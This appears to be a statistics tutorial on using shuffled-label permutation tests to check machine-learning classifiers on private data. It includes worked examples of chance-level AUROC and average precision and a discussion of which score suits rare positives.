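# Testing a machine-learning model against shuffled labels when no public benchmark exists

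## What a shuffled-label test is and which part of a benchmark it replaces

A shuffled-label test, which statisticians call a permutation test, checks whether a machine-learning model has learned anything about what it is supposed to predict. The tester first scores the model's predictions against the true answers. The tester then shuffles the answers at random among the cases, which destroys any real connection between a case and its answer, and scores the same modelling procedure again. This is usually repeated hundreds or thousands of times. The spread of the shuffled scores, called the permutation null, shows what luck alone produces on this data. If the real score is higher than nearly all of the shuffled scores, luck is a poor explanation for the result.

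The models here are classifiers, which take the features of a case, such as the pixels of a scan or the words of a message, and output a number that is higher the more the case looks like a positive. The label is the true answer for that case, positive or negative, and the prevalence is the share of cases that are positive. Practitioners use "score" for both the number a classifier gives one case and the figure that summarizes its performance on all cases. Here, "case score" means the first and "score" alone means the second.

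A model can memorise its training cases, so a fair score needs held-out cases, meaning cases not used to fit the model or to choose between versions of it. When data are too scarce to set many aside, researchers usually use cross-validation instead. They split the data into parts called folds, train on all but one fold, test on the remaining one, and repeat until they have tested on every fold.

### What a public benchmark supplies

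A model with a public benchmark hardly needs a test as elementary as the shuffled-label test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four components: a learning problem that specifies what to predict, a standard dataset with a training part and an evaluation part, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by their scores. One of their examples is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Current methods get about 99.87% of its evaluation images right, and the field considers it more or less solved. Someone whose digit reader gets 97% therefore learns that the model works but is well behind current methods.

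Someone with private data can assemble the first three components without help. Freiesleben and Zezulka also give conditions under which a score on evaluation data is a sound estimate of a model's performance on new cases from the same source. The evaluation data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. A private dataset can meet these conditions just as well as a public one can, but it has no leaderboard to show which scores are good.

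The tester also can't judge a score by comparing it with scores on a similar benchmark. Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, but accuracies do not, even when the datasets are similar. An accuracy of 90% on someone else's data therefore doesn't show whether 80% on one's own is good. Whole fields can have this problem. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) attributes weak baselines, reporting bias and inconsistent evaluations in scientific machine learning to the lack of a common standard.

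A permutation null replaces only one small part of a missing benchmark, the chance floor, which is the range of scores that a model with nothing to learn would get on the same cases. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) tests whether a classifier can tell from brain signals which digit a person is silently saying. The classifier was right in 22.6% of 1,000 test cases. When the researchers shuffled the 1,000 labels 100,000 times, the median accuracy was 10.0%, as expected with ten equally common digits, and 99% of the shuffles scored 12.2% or lower. The classifier therefore did better than chance. But MNIST also has ten digits and about the same chance floor, and an accuracy of 22.6% there would be dreadful. Only other people's results on the same task can show whether a score above chance is a good one.

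### The test in seven steps

1. Choose the score, and choose a significance level before looking at any results. The level, written α, is the risk of a false alarm that the tester will accept. Common choices are 0.05 and 0.01.
2. Train the classifier on the true labels and compute its score on the held-out cases. This is the observed score.
3. Shuffle the labels. Deal the same labels out again at random among the cases and leave the features where they are. The number of positives stays the same; only their owners change.
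4. Compute the score again, in exactly the same way, with the shuffled labels in place of the true ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep every score. Together these scores form the permutation null.
6. Find the share of shuffled scores that are at least as good as the observed score. This is the p-value, apart from a small correction that random shuffling calls for.
7. If the p-value is no larger than α, reject the null hypothesis.

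The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, in this case that the labels and features are unrelated. The p-value is the probability of getting a score at least as good as the observed one if that claim is true. People often misread it as the probability that the model is useless, which a shuffled-label test cannot estimate.

Step 3 assumes that the labels are exchangeable, which means that, if the null hypothesis is true, swapping them between cases doesn't change their joint distribution. Loosely, every arrangement of those labels must have been equally likely. Otherwise, the shuffled labels don't fairly represent what might have happened. Ten scans of the same patient break the assumption, because they nearly always share a label and a plain shuffle spreads their labels across other patients. Sometimes the remedy is to shuffle larger units. In *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026), the cases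 come in buckets, each with a single label, and the researchers shuffle the labels between whole buckets.

### Six cases by hand

Six held-out cases are few enough to work through without a computer. Say a classifier gives them these case scores: A 0.91, B 0.84, C 0.60, D 0.42, E 0.33, F 0.10. Three of the six are positive. Match each positive with each negative, which makes nine pairs, and count the pairs in which the positive has the higher case score. (Divided by nine, this count is the AUROC, a common score for rankings.)

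Suppose the true positives are A, B and D. A and B both rank above all three negatives, which makes six correct pairs. D ranks above E and F but below C, which adds two more. The observed score is eight out of nine.

Now shuffle. The case scores stay fixed, and three positive labels go to the six cases in every possible way. The first label can go to any of six cases, the second to any of the remaining five and the third to any of four, which makes 120 sequences. Each set of three cases turns up in six different orders, so there are 120/6 = 20 distinct labelings. With so few, there is no need to sample at random. All 20 fit in a table:

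| Correct pairs | Cases holding the positive labels | Labelings | Share of labelings at least this good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | ABC | 1 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 8 | ABD | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 7 | ABE, ACD | 2 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| 6 | ABF, ACE, BCD | 3 | 7/20 = 0.35 |
| 5 | ACF, ADE, BCE | 3 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| 4 | ADF, BCF, BDE | 3 | 13/20 = 0.65 |
| 3 | AEF, BDF, CDE | 3 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| 2 | BEF, CDF | 2 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
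| 1 | CEF | 1 | 19/20 = 0.95 |
| 0 | DEF | 1 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

The third column is the permutation null. It is symmetrical around 4.5 of the nine pairs, the average for a classifier with no information. The last column gives the p-values. Two of the 20 labelings, the observed one (ABD) and ABC, get at least eight pairs right, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. A classifier with no information would do this well one time in ten, even though eight pairs out of nine, or 89%, sounds like a strong result.

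If the true positives had been A, B and C, the ranking would have been perfect and p would have been 1/20, the smallest value this dataset can yield. Six cases are too few to distinguish an excellent classifier from a lucky one, and no result could have been significant at α = 0.01.

### Where the test comes from

The number 20 has the same role in the best-known early account of the idea, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1935 in *The Design of Experiments*. An anthology later reprinted the chapter as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956). A lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter gives her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and she has to sort them. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so a person with no such ability picks all four correctly one time in 70, and gets three right and one wrong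 16 times in 70.

To judge that second result, Fisher adds the one perfect sorting and gets 17 in 70, which is far too common to count as evidence. This is why step 6 uses the words "at least as good". A result can be rare and still fail to show skill if chance would often have produced a better one. Fisher also considers six cups, three of each kind. There are only 20 ways to choose, so even a perfect sorting would happen by chance 1 time in 20, and an experimenter who disregards results that common would learn nothing from the test. With twelve cups there are 924 ways, and the lady can mix up one pair and still be convincing, because chance would do at least that well only 37 times in 924.

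The lady corresponds to the classifier, the cups to the cases, and the order of pouring to the label. The tea experimenter sets the order with dice or cards, so every arrangement is equally likely, but diagnoses are not assigned at random. Because of this difference, Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, call the tea experiment a randomization test and keep the term permutation test for data sampled from populations. Their example of a permutation test is Fisher's 1936 thought experiment comparing the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. The shuffling there rests on the assumption that, under the null hypothesis, all 200 heights are independent draws from one distribution. Shuffled-label tests of classifiers are nearly always permutation tests in this sense. With no random assignment to guarantee exchangeability, the tester has to argue for it.

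Fisher assumed that the experimenter would go through every possible arrangement, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) recount in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. This soon becomes impractical, since two groups of five allow 252 arrangements and two groups of ten allow 184,756. In 1957 Dwass proposed an "almost obvious" solution, which was to base the decision on a random sample of the permutations. He also derived bounds on how much sampling reduces the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a signal of a given size. Nearly every shuffled-label test today uses a random sample.

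Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, applied the method to classifiers of brain images. Brain imaging studies, like many private datasets, have a great many measurements per person but few people, so a training algorithm can easily find a pattern that matches the labels by accident. They trained a linear classifier on the thickness of the cortex, using scans of 50 patients with Alzheimer-type dementia and 50 healthy people of matching age. Its accuracy levelled off at 71% with 40 training scans. They then relabelled the scans at random 10,000 times and repeated all of the training and cross-validation each time.

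Golland and Fischl's most useful result is that testing on more cases can lower the p-value even when the error rate barely changes. When they tested on 10, 20 and 40 scans at a time, the error rate was 30%, 29% and 29%, but the p-value fell from 0.17 to 0.05 to 0.007, because a score of about 70% is harder to reach by luck on 40 scans than on 10. They call statistical significance a "weaker guarantee" than a bound on how far the measured error might be from the true one.

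By 2010, the label shuffle was a standard tool in computational biology. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes it alongside a second test, which shuffles the features within each class to check whether a classifier uses dependencies between features.

Researchers in 2026 still use the label shuffle in much the same form, and it still reveals scores that look better than they are. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies it to probes, small classifiers that work on the internal activations of a larger model, in this case a model of electrical brain recordings. One probe for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia reached an AUROC of 0.670, compared with an average of 0.517 for shuffled labels. The shuffled scores had a standard deviation of 0.106, and the difference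 was not significant at the conventional 0.05 level (p = 0.099). Even where the shuffles did show that a probe depended on the labels, the researchers declined to conclude that one model was better than another or that the result was free of confounding.

The warning about confounding is as old as the test, and it matters for classifiers because they are very good at finding confounds. Fisher imagined that all the milk-first cups had sugar in them and the others had none. The lady would sort the cups by sweetness and get them either all right or all wrong. She would score a perfect result in 35 trials out of 70, even if she couldn't taste the order of pouring.

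### A running example: 1,000 cases, 20 of them positive

Suppose a team has trained a classifier to detect something rare and has held out 1,000 labelled cases for testing. Twenty of them are positive, a prevalence of 2%. The cases are private, such as patient records or a company's incident reports, so nobody else has published or will publish a result on them.

The test is in principle the same as in the six-case table, but it has 19,600 (20 × 980) positive-negative pairs instead of nine and about 3.4 × 10<sup>41</sup> possible labelings instead of 20. That is too many to enumerate, so the team will have to sample its shuffles, as Dwass proposed.

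The team has to make several decisions before running the test, and a careless choice on any of them can make the result misleading. It needs a score that the 980 negatives don't dominate, and it needs to know that score's chance level, which at this prevalence is 0.5 for AUROC but only about 0.02 for AUPRC, another score for rankings. It has to decide whether to retrain the model for each shuffle or only rescore the existing predictions against the shuffled labels. It also has to check whether the 20 positives are separate cases, because if twelve of them come from one patient, the plain shuffle is wrong.

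How to interpret the p-value also depends on the number of shuffles and on how many other models the team tried before choosing this one. A p-value of 0.3 would not rule out a weak but real signal, because the test could easily miss one with only twenty positives. Even a tiny p-value would not show whether a much simpler rule, such as flagging the longest records, would have done just as well.

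## Choosing a score when positives are rare

The team in the running example needs one number for how well its classifier did on the 1,000 held-out cases. Most people would choose accuracy, the share of cases a classifier gets right. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) had a language model go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common score for two-class problems at two of the three, with a share above 50%.

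### Why accuracy fails

A classifier that always answers "negative" gets 980 of the 1,000 cases right, an accuracy of 98%. In general, its accuracy is one minus the prevalence, so it gets 99% when one case in 100 is positive, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out. Classifiers often end up doing this by accident. The usual cut-off for flagging a case is a case score of 0.5, and a classifier trained on data where positives are rare may never give a score that high, even if it ranks most of the positives near the top.

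The shuffled-label test can't work with accuracy as the score if the classifier labels every case negative. Shuffling leaves the number of positives at 20, so the classifier's accuracy is 98% no matter which cases hold the positive labels. Every shuffled score equals the observed score, and because ties count as "at least as good", p = 1. This would be true even if the classifier ranked all 20 positives above all 980 negatives.

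Accuracy can also fail to show the skill of a classifier that does flag some cases. Suppose the classifier flags 20 of the 1,000 cases and 10 of them are positive. This is a very good result, since flagging 20 cases at random would find 0.4 positives on average. But the classifier has also missed 10 positives and raised 10 false alarms, so its accuracy is again 98%. If the team retrains the model on each shuffle, the retrained models have nothing to learn and may well flag nothing at all, in which case they also score 98% and p is again 1.

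A popular fix is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positives and the share of negatives that the classifier gets right. A classifier that always predicts "negative" then scores 50% instead of 98%, which better reflects how poor it is. But if neither the real nor the shuffled models flag any cases, they all score 50% and p is still 1. Applying a cut-off discards the ranking of the cases, and no score computed from the resulting yes-or-no predictions can recover it. A threshold-free score is better because it uses the ranking directly.

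### AUROC and average precision

The two most widely used threshold-free scores are both calculated by sorting the cases by case score, highest first, and lowering the cut-off one case at a time. Each step gives a value for recall (the share of positives flagged so far), the false positive rate (the share of negatives flagged so far) and precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive).

Plotting recall against the false positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a random positive has a higher case score than a random negative, with ties counted as half, which is why counting pairs was enough to compute it in the six-case table.

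The AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall. The simplest way to compute it is average precision, the mean of the precision values measured at each positive going down the ranked list.

Suppose a model ranks ten cases, with positives at ranks 1 and 4. The other eight are negative, which makes 2 × 8 = 16 positive-negative pairs. The positive at rank 1 is ranked above all eight negatives and the one at rank 4 is ranked above six, so AUROC = 14/16 = 0.875. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each positive's rank. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, because two of the first four cases are positive, so average precision is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

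The two numbers aren't on the same scale, since only the chance level of AUPRC moves with the prevalence. That difference comes from precision, which depends on how many negatives there are to raise false alarms:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose the team's classifier, at some cut-off, finds 80% of the positives and wrongly flags 5% of the negatives. In the running example, that makes 16 true positives and 49 false ones, for a precision of 16/65, or about 0.25. If 500 of the 1,000 cases were positive instead, the same two rates would give 400 true positives and 25 false ones, for a precision of about 0.94. The classifier separates the classes equally well in both situations, and its point on the ROC curve is the same, but a much larger share of the flagged cases are false alarms when positives are rare.

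### The case for AUPRC

Researchers have disagreed for twenty years about whether that sensitivity to prevalence is a virtue. The older advice, usually credited to Davis and Goadrich (2006), is to prefer precision-recall when positives are rare. In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, they warned that ROC curves can look too optimistic on skewed data. When negatives are very numerous, a large increase in false positives barely changes the false positive rate but immediately lowers precision.

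They also constructed a case with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, close to the running example, in which the two areas rank two models in opposite order. One model has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, because it puts more than half of the positives very high in the list. The other has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of only 0.038. Which model is better surely depends on whether anyone will look further down the list than the first dozen cases.

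Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) supported the claim in their title, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, with simulations and a re-analysis of real tools. In the simulations, two classifiers had the same AUROC of 0.8, but the one that ranked more of its positives near the top had the higher AUPRC, on both balanced and imbalanced data. The re-analysis compared five tools for finding genes of a certain kind in a worm genome, with 111 positives among 13,555 candidates. The tool with the best AUROC, at 0.886, had an AUPRC of 0.054. Most of the candidates it ranked highly were false positives, so it was further from solving the problem than its AUROC might suggest.

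*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the advice that AUROC can mislead under severe imbalance and that the precision-recall curve is often more informative. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) studied methods that predict missing connections in networks and found that, on many networks, AUROC and AUPRC ranked the methods quite differently once negatives outnumbered positives ten to one. It recommends AUPRC or precision at one fixed cut-off.

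### The case against it

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue against the claim that AUPRC is the better score whenever positives are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommended looking at precision-recall curves, which is different from ranking models by the area under them.

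The mathematical part begins with a theorem that puts both scores in the same form. Write FPR(t) for the false positive rate when the cut-off is t, and let t run over the case scores of the positives. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases scoring above t]

The ten-case list makes a quick check. No negatives outrank the positive at rank 1, and two of the eight outrank the one at rank 4, so the false positive rates are 0 and 0.25. Their average is 0.125, and AUROC = 0.875 as before. For AUPRC, divide 0.25 by the 0.4 of the list that reaches down to rank 4, which gives 0.625. Multiply by the 0.8 of cases that are negative to get 0.5, average that with the 0 from rank 1, and subtract from 1. The result is 0.75. (On a short list the positive itself has to count among the cases above the cut-off for this to match average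 precision.)

Apart from the fixed share of negatives, the formulas differ only in that AUPRC divides by the share of cases flagged so far. AUROC therefore weights all false positives equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to those near the top of the ranking, where the classifier has flagged few cases. This difference does not depend on positives being rare.

Their second theorem concerns mistakes, meaning negatives ranked directly above positives. If the positives in the ten-case list are at ranks 2 and 4, there are two mistakes, and swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.8125 to 0.875. Fixing the upper mistake raises average precision from 0.5 to 0.75, but fixing the lower one raises it only to 0.58. According to the theorem, correcting any mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, while AUPRC rises more when the mistake is higher in the ranking. Average precision has exceptions. With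 eight cases and positives at ranks 5, 6 and 8, moving the last positive up one place adds 0.018, while moving the first one up adds 0.017. Such exceptions occur only when positives are close together below a run of negatives, so they hardly affect the argument.

A third theorem concerns two groups of patients, one with far fewer positives than the other, and a classifier whose scores are accurate probabilities in the low-prevalence group. As the share of positives in that group approaches zero, the mistake whose correction would raise AUPRC the most becomes almost certain to lie entirely within the other group. Choosing models by AUPRC therefore tends to favor improvements for patients who are already at higher risk.

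McDermott and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with two groups, whose prevalences were 5% and 1%, and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. At each step they corrected the single mistake whose correction would most improve the chosen score. In a more realistic version, they tried 15 small random rearrangements of the ranking and kept the best. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups about equally. Selecting by AUPRC made the groups' performance diverge, and in the realistic version the AUROC of the low-prevalence group fell.

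The evidence from real data is weaker. Experiments with many models on four standard fairness datasets, with sex and race as the groups, tested whether a high overall AUPRC was associated with a larger advantage for the higher-prevalence group than a high overall AUROC was. The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. The effect grew with the difference in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905, p = 0.002), but even the largest differences were well short of the five-to-one ratio in the synthetic experiments. The theorem also requires accurate probabilities, which many classifiers don't produce. A team has reason to worry about AUPRC if its subgroups differ a lot in prevalence, but the harm is more of a theoretical possibility if the differences are mild.

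### What prevalence does and doesn't change

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) challenged the other half of the older advice, the belief that imbalance inflates AUROC. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same across all three ratios, while its AUPRC changed drastically. They tried to correct AUPRC for prevalence by subtracting the chance level, dividing by it or rescaling, but none of these worked because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

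The result holds only if the extra negatives resemble the old ones, and in private datasets they may not. Suppose the team's classifier has an AUROC of 0.80 on its 980 negatives. The team then adds 9,020 blank or obviously irrelevant records, and the classifier ranks all of them below every positive. Each positive now ranks above 9,020 more negatives, so AUROC rises to (0.80 × 980 + 9,020)/10,000 = 0.98. Average precision doesn't change, because the added records all rank below the lowest positive. Richardson and colleagues produced the same effect with real antibody data and argue that the higher AUROC correctly reflects an easier problem. That is true, but a tester may not notice that the problem has become easier. Such padding can also make a shuffled-label test significant, because telling positives from irrelevant records is a real ability, even though it isn't the one the team wants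 to test. The team should decide which negatives belong in the data before it debates which score to use.

The reliability of an AUROC depends on the number of positives. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) used health records in which 0.92% of cases involved a suicide attempt, and varied both the size of the data and the event rate. Bias, instability and poor confidence intervals depended on the number of events rather than the event rate, and with 1,000 events the bias was close to zero. *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting* (Minus, 2023), the thesis behind the study, compares datasets that have different event rates but similar numbers of events. For example, 50,000 cases at the full rate and 100,000 cases at half the rate both contain about 460 events. In such pairs, results were not systematically worse at the lower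 rate.

This is no reassurance for a team with 20 positives. In the thesis's smallest setting, which had 23 events, one type of 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of a logistic regression was almost 0.4 wide on average. Those 23 events were used for both training and cross-validated testing, so the running example is somewhat better off because it uses its 20 positives only for testing. Still, no choice of score will make up for having so few positives among 1,000 cases, although the same 2% prevalence would be fine with 50,000.

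Later papers have mostly stopped naming one score as better. But Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, favour AUROC. They see no grounds for calling it misleading and object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation and ignores true negatives, which usually matter in medicine. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), from a competition on detecting early cancer of the oesophagus, prefers neither score in general. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both for its own purpose, which is to find as many positives as possible while capping the share of false alarms among the flagged cases. AUROC doesn't control that share, and AUPRC does the reverse of what is needed by fixing the recall and then reducing the false alarms.

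### Which signals each score can detect

Much of this disagreement doesn't affect a shuffled-label test. The observed and shuffled scores come from the same cases at the same prevalence, so the team doesn't have to decide whether 0.886 overstates performance or 0.054 is poor. The choice of score still matters because scores differ in which patterns they can distinguish from chance. Two invented rankings of the 1,000 cases show how much this can matter when the team keeps the ranking fixed and shuffles only the labels.

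In the first ranking, four of the 20 positives take the top four places and the other 16 are scattered evenly through the rest. AUROC is (4 × 1 + 16 × 0.5)/20 = 0.60, and about 6% of shuffles score at least as high, so the result isn't significant at 0.05. Average precision is above 0.20, since the top four alone contribute 4/20, and fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 scores that high.

In the other ranking, the positives sit at ranks 25, 50, 75 and so on to 500, so all of them are in the top half but none is near the top. Fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 reaches its AUROC of 0.74. The precision is 1/25 at every positive, so average precision is 0.04. A shuffle beats that whenever it puts a positive label on the top case, because that label alone contributes 1/20 = 0.05. This happens in 2% of shuffles, so p is above 0.02 and the result can't be significant at 0.01.

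AUROC is better suited to detecting a weak tendency for all the positives to rank higher, while average precision is better suited to detecting a few positives that clearly stand out. With so few positives, average precision also depends heavily on which examples rank in the first few places.

A compromise is the partial AUROC, the area under only the first stretch of the ROC curve. Richardson and colleagues recommend it when only the highest-ranked cases matter. They stop at a false positive rate of 0.1, which in the running example means 98 false alarms. On the antibody data, a modern model beat a simple baseline by only 0.02 on the full AUROC (0.89 against 0.87) but by 0.07 on the partial one. Van Calster and colleagues also object to this score, arguing that a tolerable false positive rate depends on the prevalence and on the recall achieved at that rate, so a limit fixed in advance has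 no basis in the decision the model is supposed to support. Their objection matters less for a test of whether there is any signal near the top of the ranking than for a claim that the model is useful.

### One set of predictions, several AUPRC values

Anyone who chooses AUPRC has to be careful about which software computes it. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) compared ten tools that, by their estimate, had been used in more than 3,000 published studies. Given the same predictions about which blood cells were of a certain type, the tools returned six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. In a contest on predicting a complication of pregnancy, the choice of tool could move one team from first place to last of thirteen. Most of the tools agreed on AUROC.

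The values differ because a precision-recall curve is a set of separate points, and the tools join them in different ways. Average precision uses steps. Some tools draw straight lines, which is harmless on an ROC curve but wrong here, because precision doesn't change linearly as recall increases. Davis and Goadrich give an extreme example in which the correct area was 0.031 and straight lines produced 0.50.

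Tied scores make the problem worse. Suppose a classifier gives all 1,000 cases in the running example the same case score. Its curve has only one real point, at a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02. Average precision is 0.02, which is correct for a classifier that can't distinguish positives from negatives. A tool that starts every curve at a precision of 1 and draws a straight line down to that point reports an area of 0.51. The widely used Python library scikit-learn can compute the area either way, depending on which functions the user calls.

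This can make a shuffled-label test wrong in either direction. Models retrained on shuffled labels often give every case the same case score. With the straight-line method, each of them would earn 0.51, and a real model with a correctly calculated 0.30 would look worse than chance. The opposite error is possible with PerfMeas, an R package that orders tied cases by their position in the input file. If the file lists all the positives first, a classifier that gives every case the same case score could earn a perfect result on the true labels. Shuffling would scatter the positives through the file, so the shuffled scores would drop to chance level and the useless model would pass with a tiny p-value.

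Chen and colleagues advise against straight-line interpolation and ask researchers to report the tool, its version and the method. For a shuffled-label test, it also makes sense to put the input file in random order and run the scoring function once on a constant prediction. Something is wrong if the resulting score isn't close to the prevalence.

### What a ranking score leaves out

Threshold-free scores such as AUROC don't depend on a cut-off, but using the classifier requires one to decide which cases to act on. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that the cut-off in use is sensible. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* warns that neither area-under-the-curve score shows the burden of false alarms at real-world prevalence, and that balanced accuracy can hide it as well.

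A ranking doesn't show calibration, which is whether cases given a probability of 30% turn out positive about 30% of the time. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.91, because the order of the patients doesn't change, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against the more extensive operation. A shuffled-label test using AUROC would give both versions exactly the same p-value.

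The AUROC also ignores how many false alarms are acceptable for each true positive. Doctors often use that tumour model with a cut-off of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated. Net benefit, one of the measures that Van Calster and colleagues consider essential to report, includes this trade-off. It divides the false positives by the number of false alarms that one true positive is worth, subtracts the result from the true positives, and divides by the number of cases. For the classifier with 16 true and 49 false positives, if one true positive is worth nine false alarms, the net benefit is (16 − 49/9)/1,000, or about 0.011, which is better than the zero from flagging nobody. If one true positive is worth only three false alarms, the net benefit is (16 − 49/3)/1,000, which is slightly below zero, so the team would do better not to use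 the classifier, even though its AUROC is the same.

### Fixing the choice in advance

The team should choose one primary score before anyone sees results on the held-out cases, and the intended use is the best guide. Flores and colleagues sort scores by whether the user can act on only a limited number of cases and whether the cut-off is already known. If the user can act on only K cases, the natural score is the precision among the top K. If the limit is not yet known, AUROC or AUPRC is suitable. When each case gets its own decision, they recommend net benefit for a known cut-off. For an unknown cut-off, they prefer scores that evaluate the predicted probabilities themselves, such as the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

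Many shuffled-label tests check only whether the features carry information about the label, before the model has a specific use. AUROC is the better default for these tests because it gives equal weight to every positive, its chance level doesn't depend on prevalence, and different software packages mostly compute the same value. McDermott and colleagues also recommend it for evaluation without a specific application, for screening where a missed positive is very harmful, and where several subgroups should benefit equally. They reserve AUPRC for cases where false alarms are the more serious mistake and fairness between groups isn't a concern, such as picking a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

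A team can report other scores alongside the primary one, but it shouldn't run the test on all of them and present the best result, because each extra score adds another chance of a good result by luck. Before running the test, the team can invent rankings like the two described earlier, with the kind of signal it cares about, and see which score detects that signal. It should then write down the score, the software version, the treatment of ties and the significance level.

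For the running example, the choice might depend on staffing. If reviewers can open only 50 records, the primary score could be the number of positives among the top 50, where a random ranking would place one on average. If the team only wants to know whether the records contain any signal, it should use AUROC.

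## What chance looks like for each score

Once the team has chosen a score, it can often calculate what chance would produce before shuffling any labels. The formulas assume that the classifier is already trained, its predictions stay fixed and the held-out cases are independent. If the labels are also unrelated to the features, the 20 positives are equally likely to occupy any 20 of the 1,000 places in the ranking.

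### AUROC

The AUROC of a random ranking averages 0.5 at any prevalence. To see how far it strays from 0.5, consider one positive. It outranks some share of the negatives, and in a random ranking that share is about equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A quantity like that has a variance of 1/12. AUROC is the average of these shares over all P positives, so its variance is roughly 1/(12P). The shares aren't quite independent, because every positive competes with the same N negatives. The exact formula, which assumes no tied case scores, allows for this:

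variance of AUROC = (P + N + 1) / (12PN)

For three positives and three negatives, the formula gives a variance of 7/108, which exactly matches the variance across the 20 labelings in the six-case table when each pair count is divided by nine.

For the running example, the standard deviation is 0.0652. Increasing the number of negatives from 980 to a million would lower it only to 0.0645, because the 20 positives determine nearly all of the spread. The distribution is close to a bell curve, so about 5% of random rankings score more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The team therefore needs an AUROC of about 0.61 for significance at 0.05.

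### Average precision

The mean of average precision takes a few more lines. Let n be the number of cases. Rank i holds a positive with probability P/n. If it does, the other P − 1 positives are spread at random over the remaining n − 1 ranks, and on average (i − 1)(P − 1)/(n − 1) of them lie above rank i. The expected precision at that positive is therefore

[1 + (i − 1)(P − 1)/(n − 1)] / i

Average precision adds up these precisions and divides by P. Multiplying by the probability P/n and dividing by P leaves a factor of 1/n, so

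mean = (1/n) × sum over all ranks of [1/i + (1 − 1/i)(P − 1)/(n − 1)]

Write H for 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. The terms 1/i add up to H and the terms 1 − 1/i add up to n − H, which gives

mean = (1/n) × [H + (P − 1)(n − H)/(n − 1)]

*Average precision at cutoff k under random rankings* (Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk, 2026) derives a more general version for recommender systems, where only the first k places count.

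Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, reached the same values by a longer method. For five documents, two of them relevant, he listed all ten possible rankings and averaged their scores to get 0.593, well above the 0.40 that most researchers would have assumed. The formula gives 0.5925, and the difference comes from rounding in his table. Listing every ranking soon becomes impractical, since 100 documents with 10 relevant ones allow more than 17 trillion rankings, so he also wrote a short program that sums over the possible ranks of each relevant document. For ten documents, four of them relevant, the program and the formula both give 0.5285979.

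### Why "chance equals prevalence" is too low

The chance level of AUPRC equals the prevalence in a very large sample, but it is higher in a smaller one. MedCalc's *Precision–Recall Curves*, a page from a statistics software manual, follows the usual rule of treating the two as equal. For a condition affecting 2% of the population, it describes an AUPRC of 0.30 as a 15-fold lift over the baseline of 0.02. With 1,000 cases, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.026, so the lift is only about 11-fold.

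The rule goes wrong because average precision looks at precision only where there is a positive, and that positive always counts towards its own precision. Subtracting P/n from the formula shows how much this adds:

mean − prevalence = (H − 1)(n − P) / [n(n − 1)]

When positives are rare, this is close to (H − 1)/n, which for 1,000 cases is about 0.0065 whether there are five positives or 20. Adding 0.0065 changes a prevalence of 10% little but more than doubles one of 0.5%.

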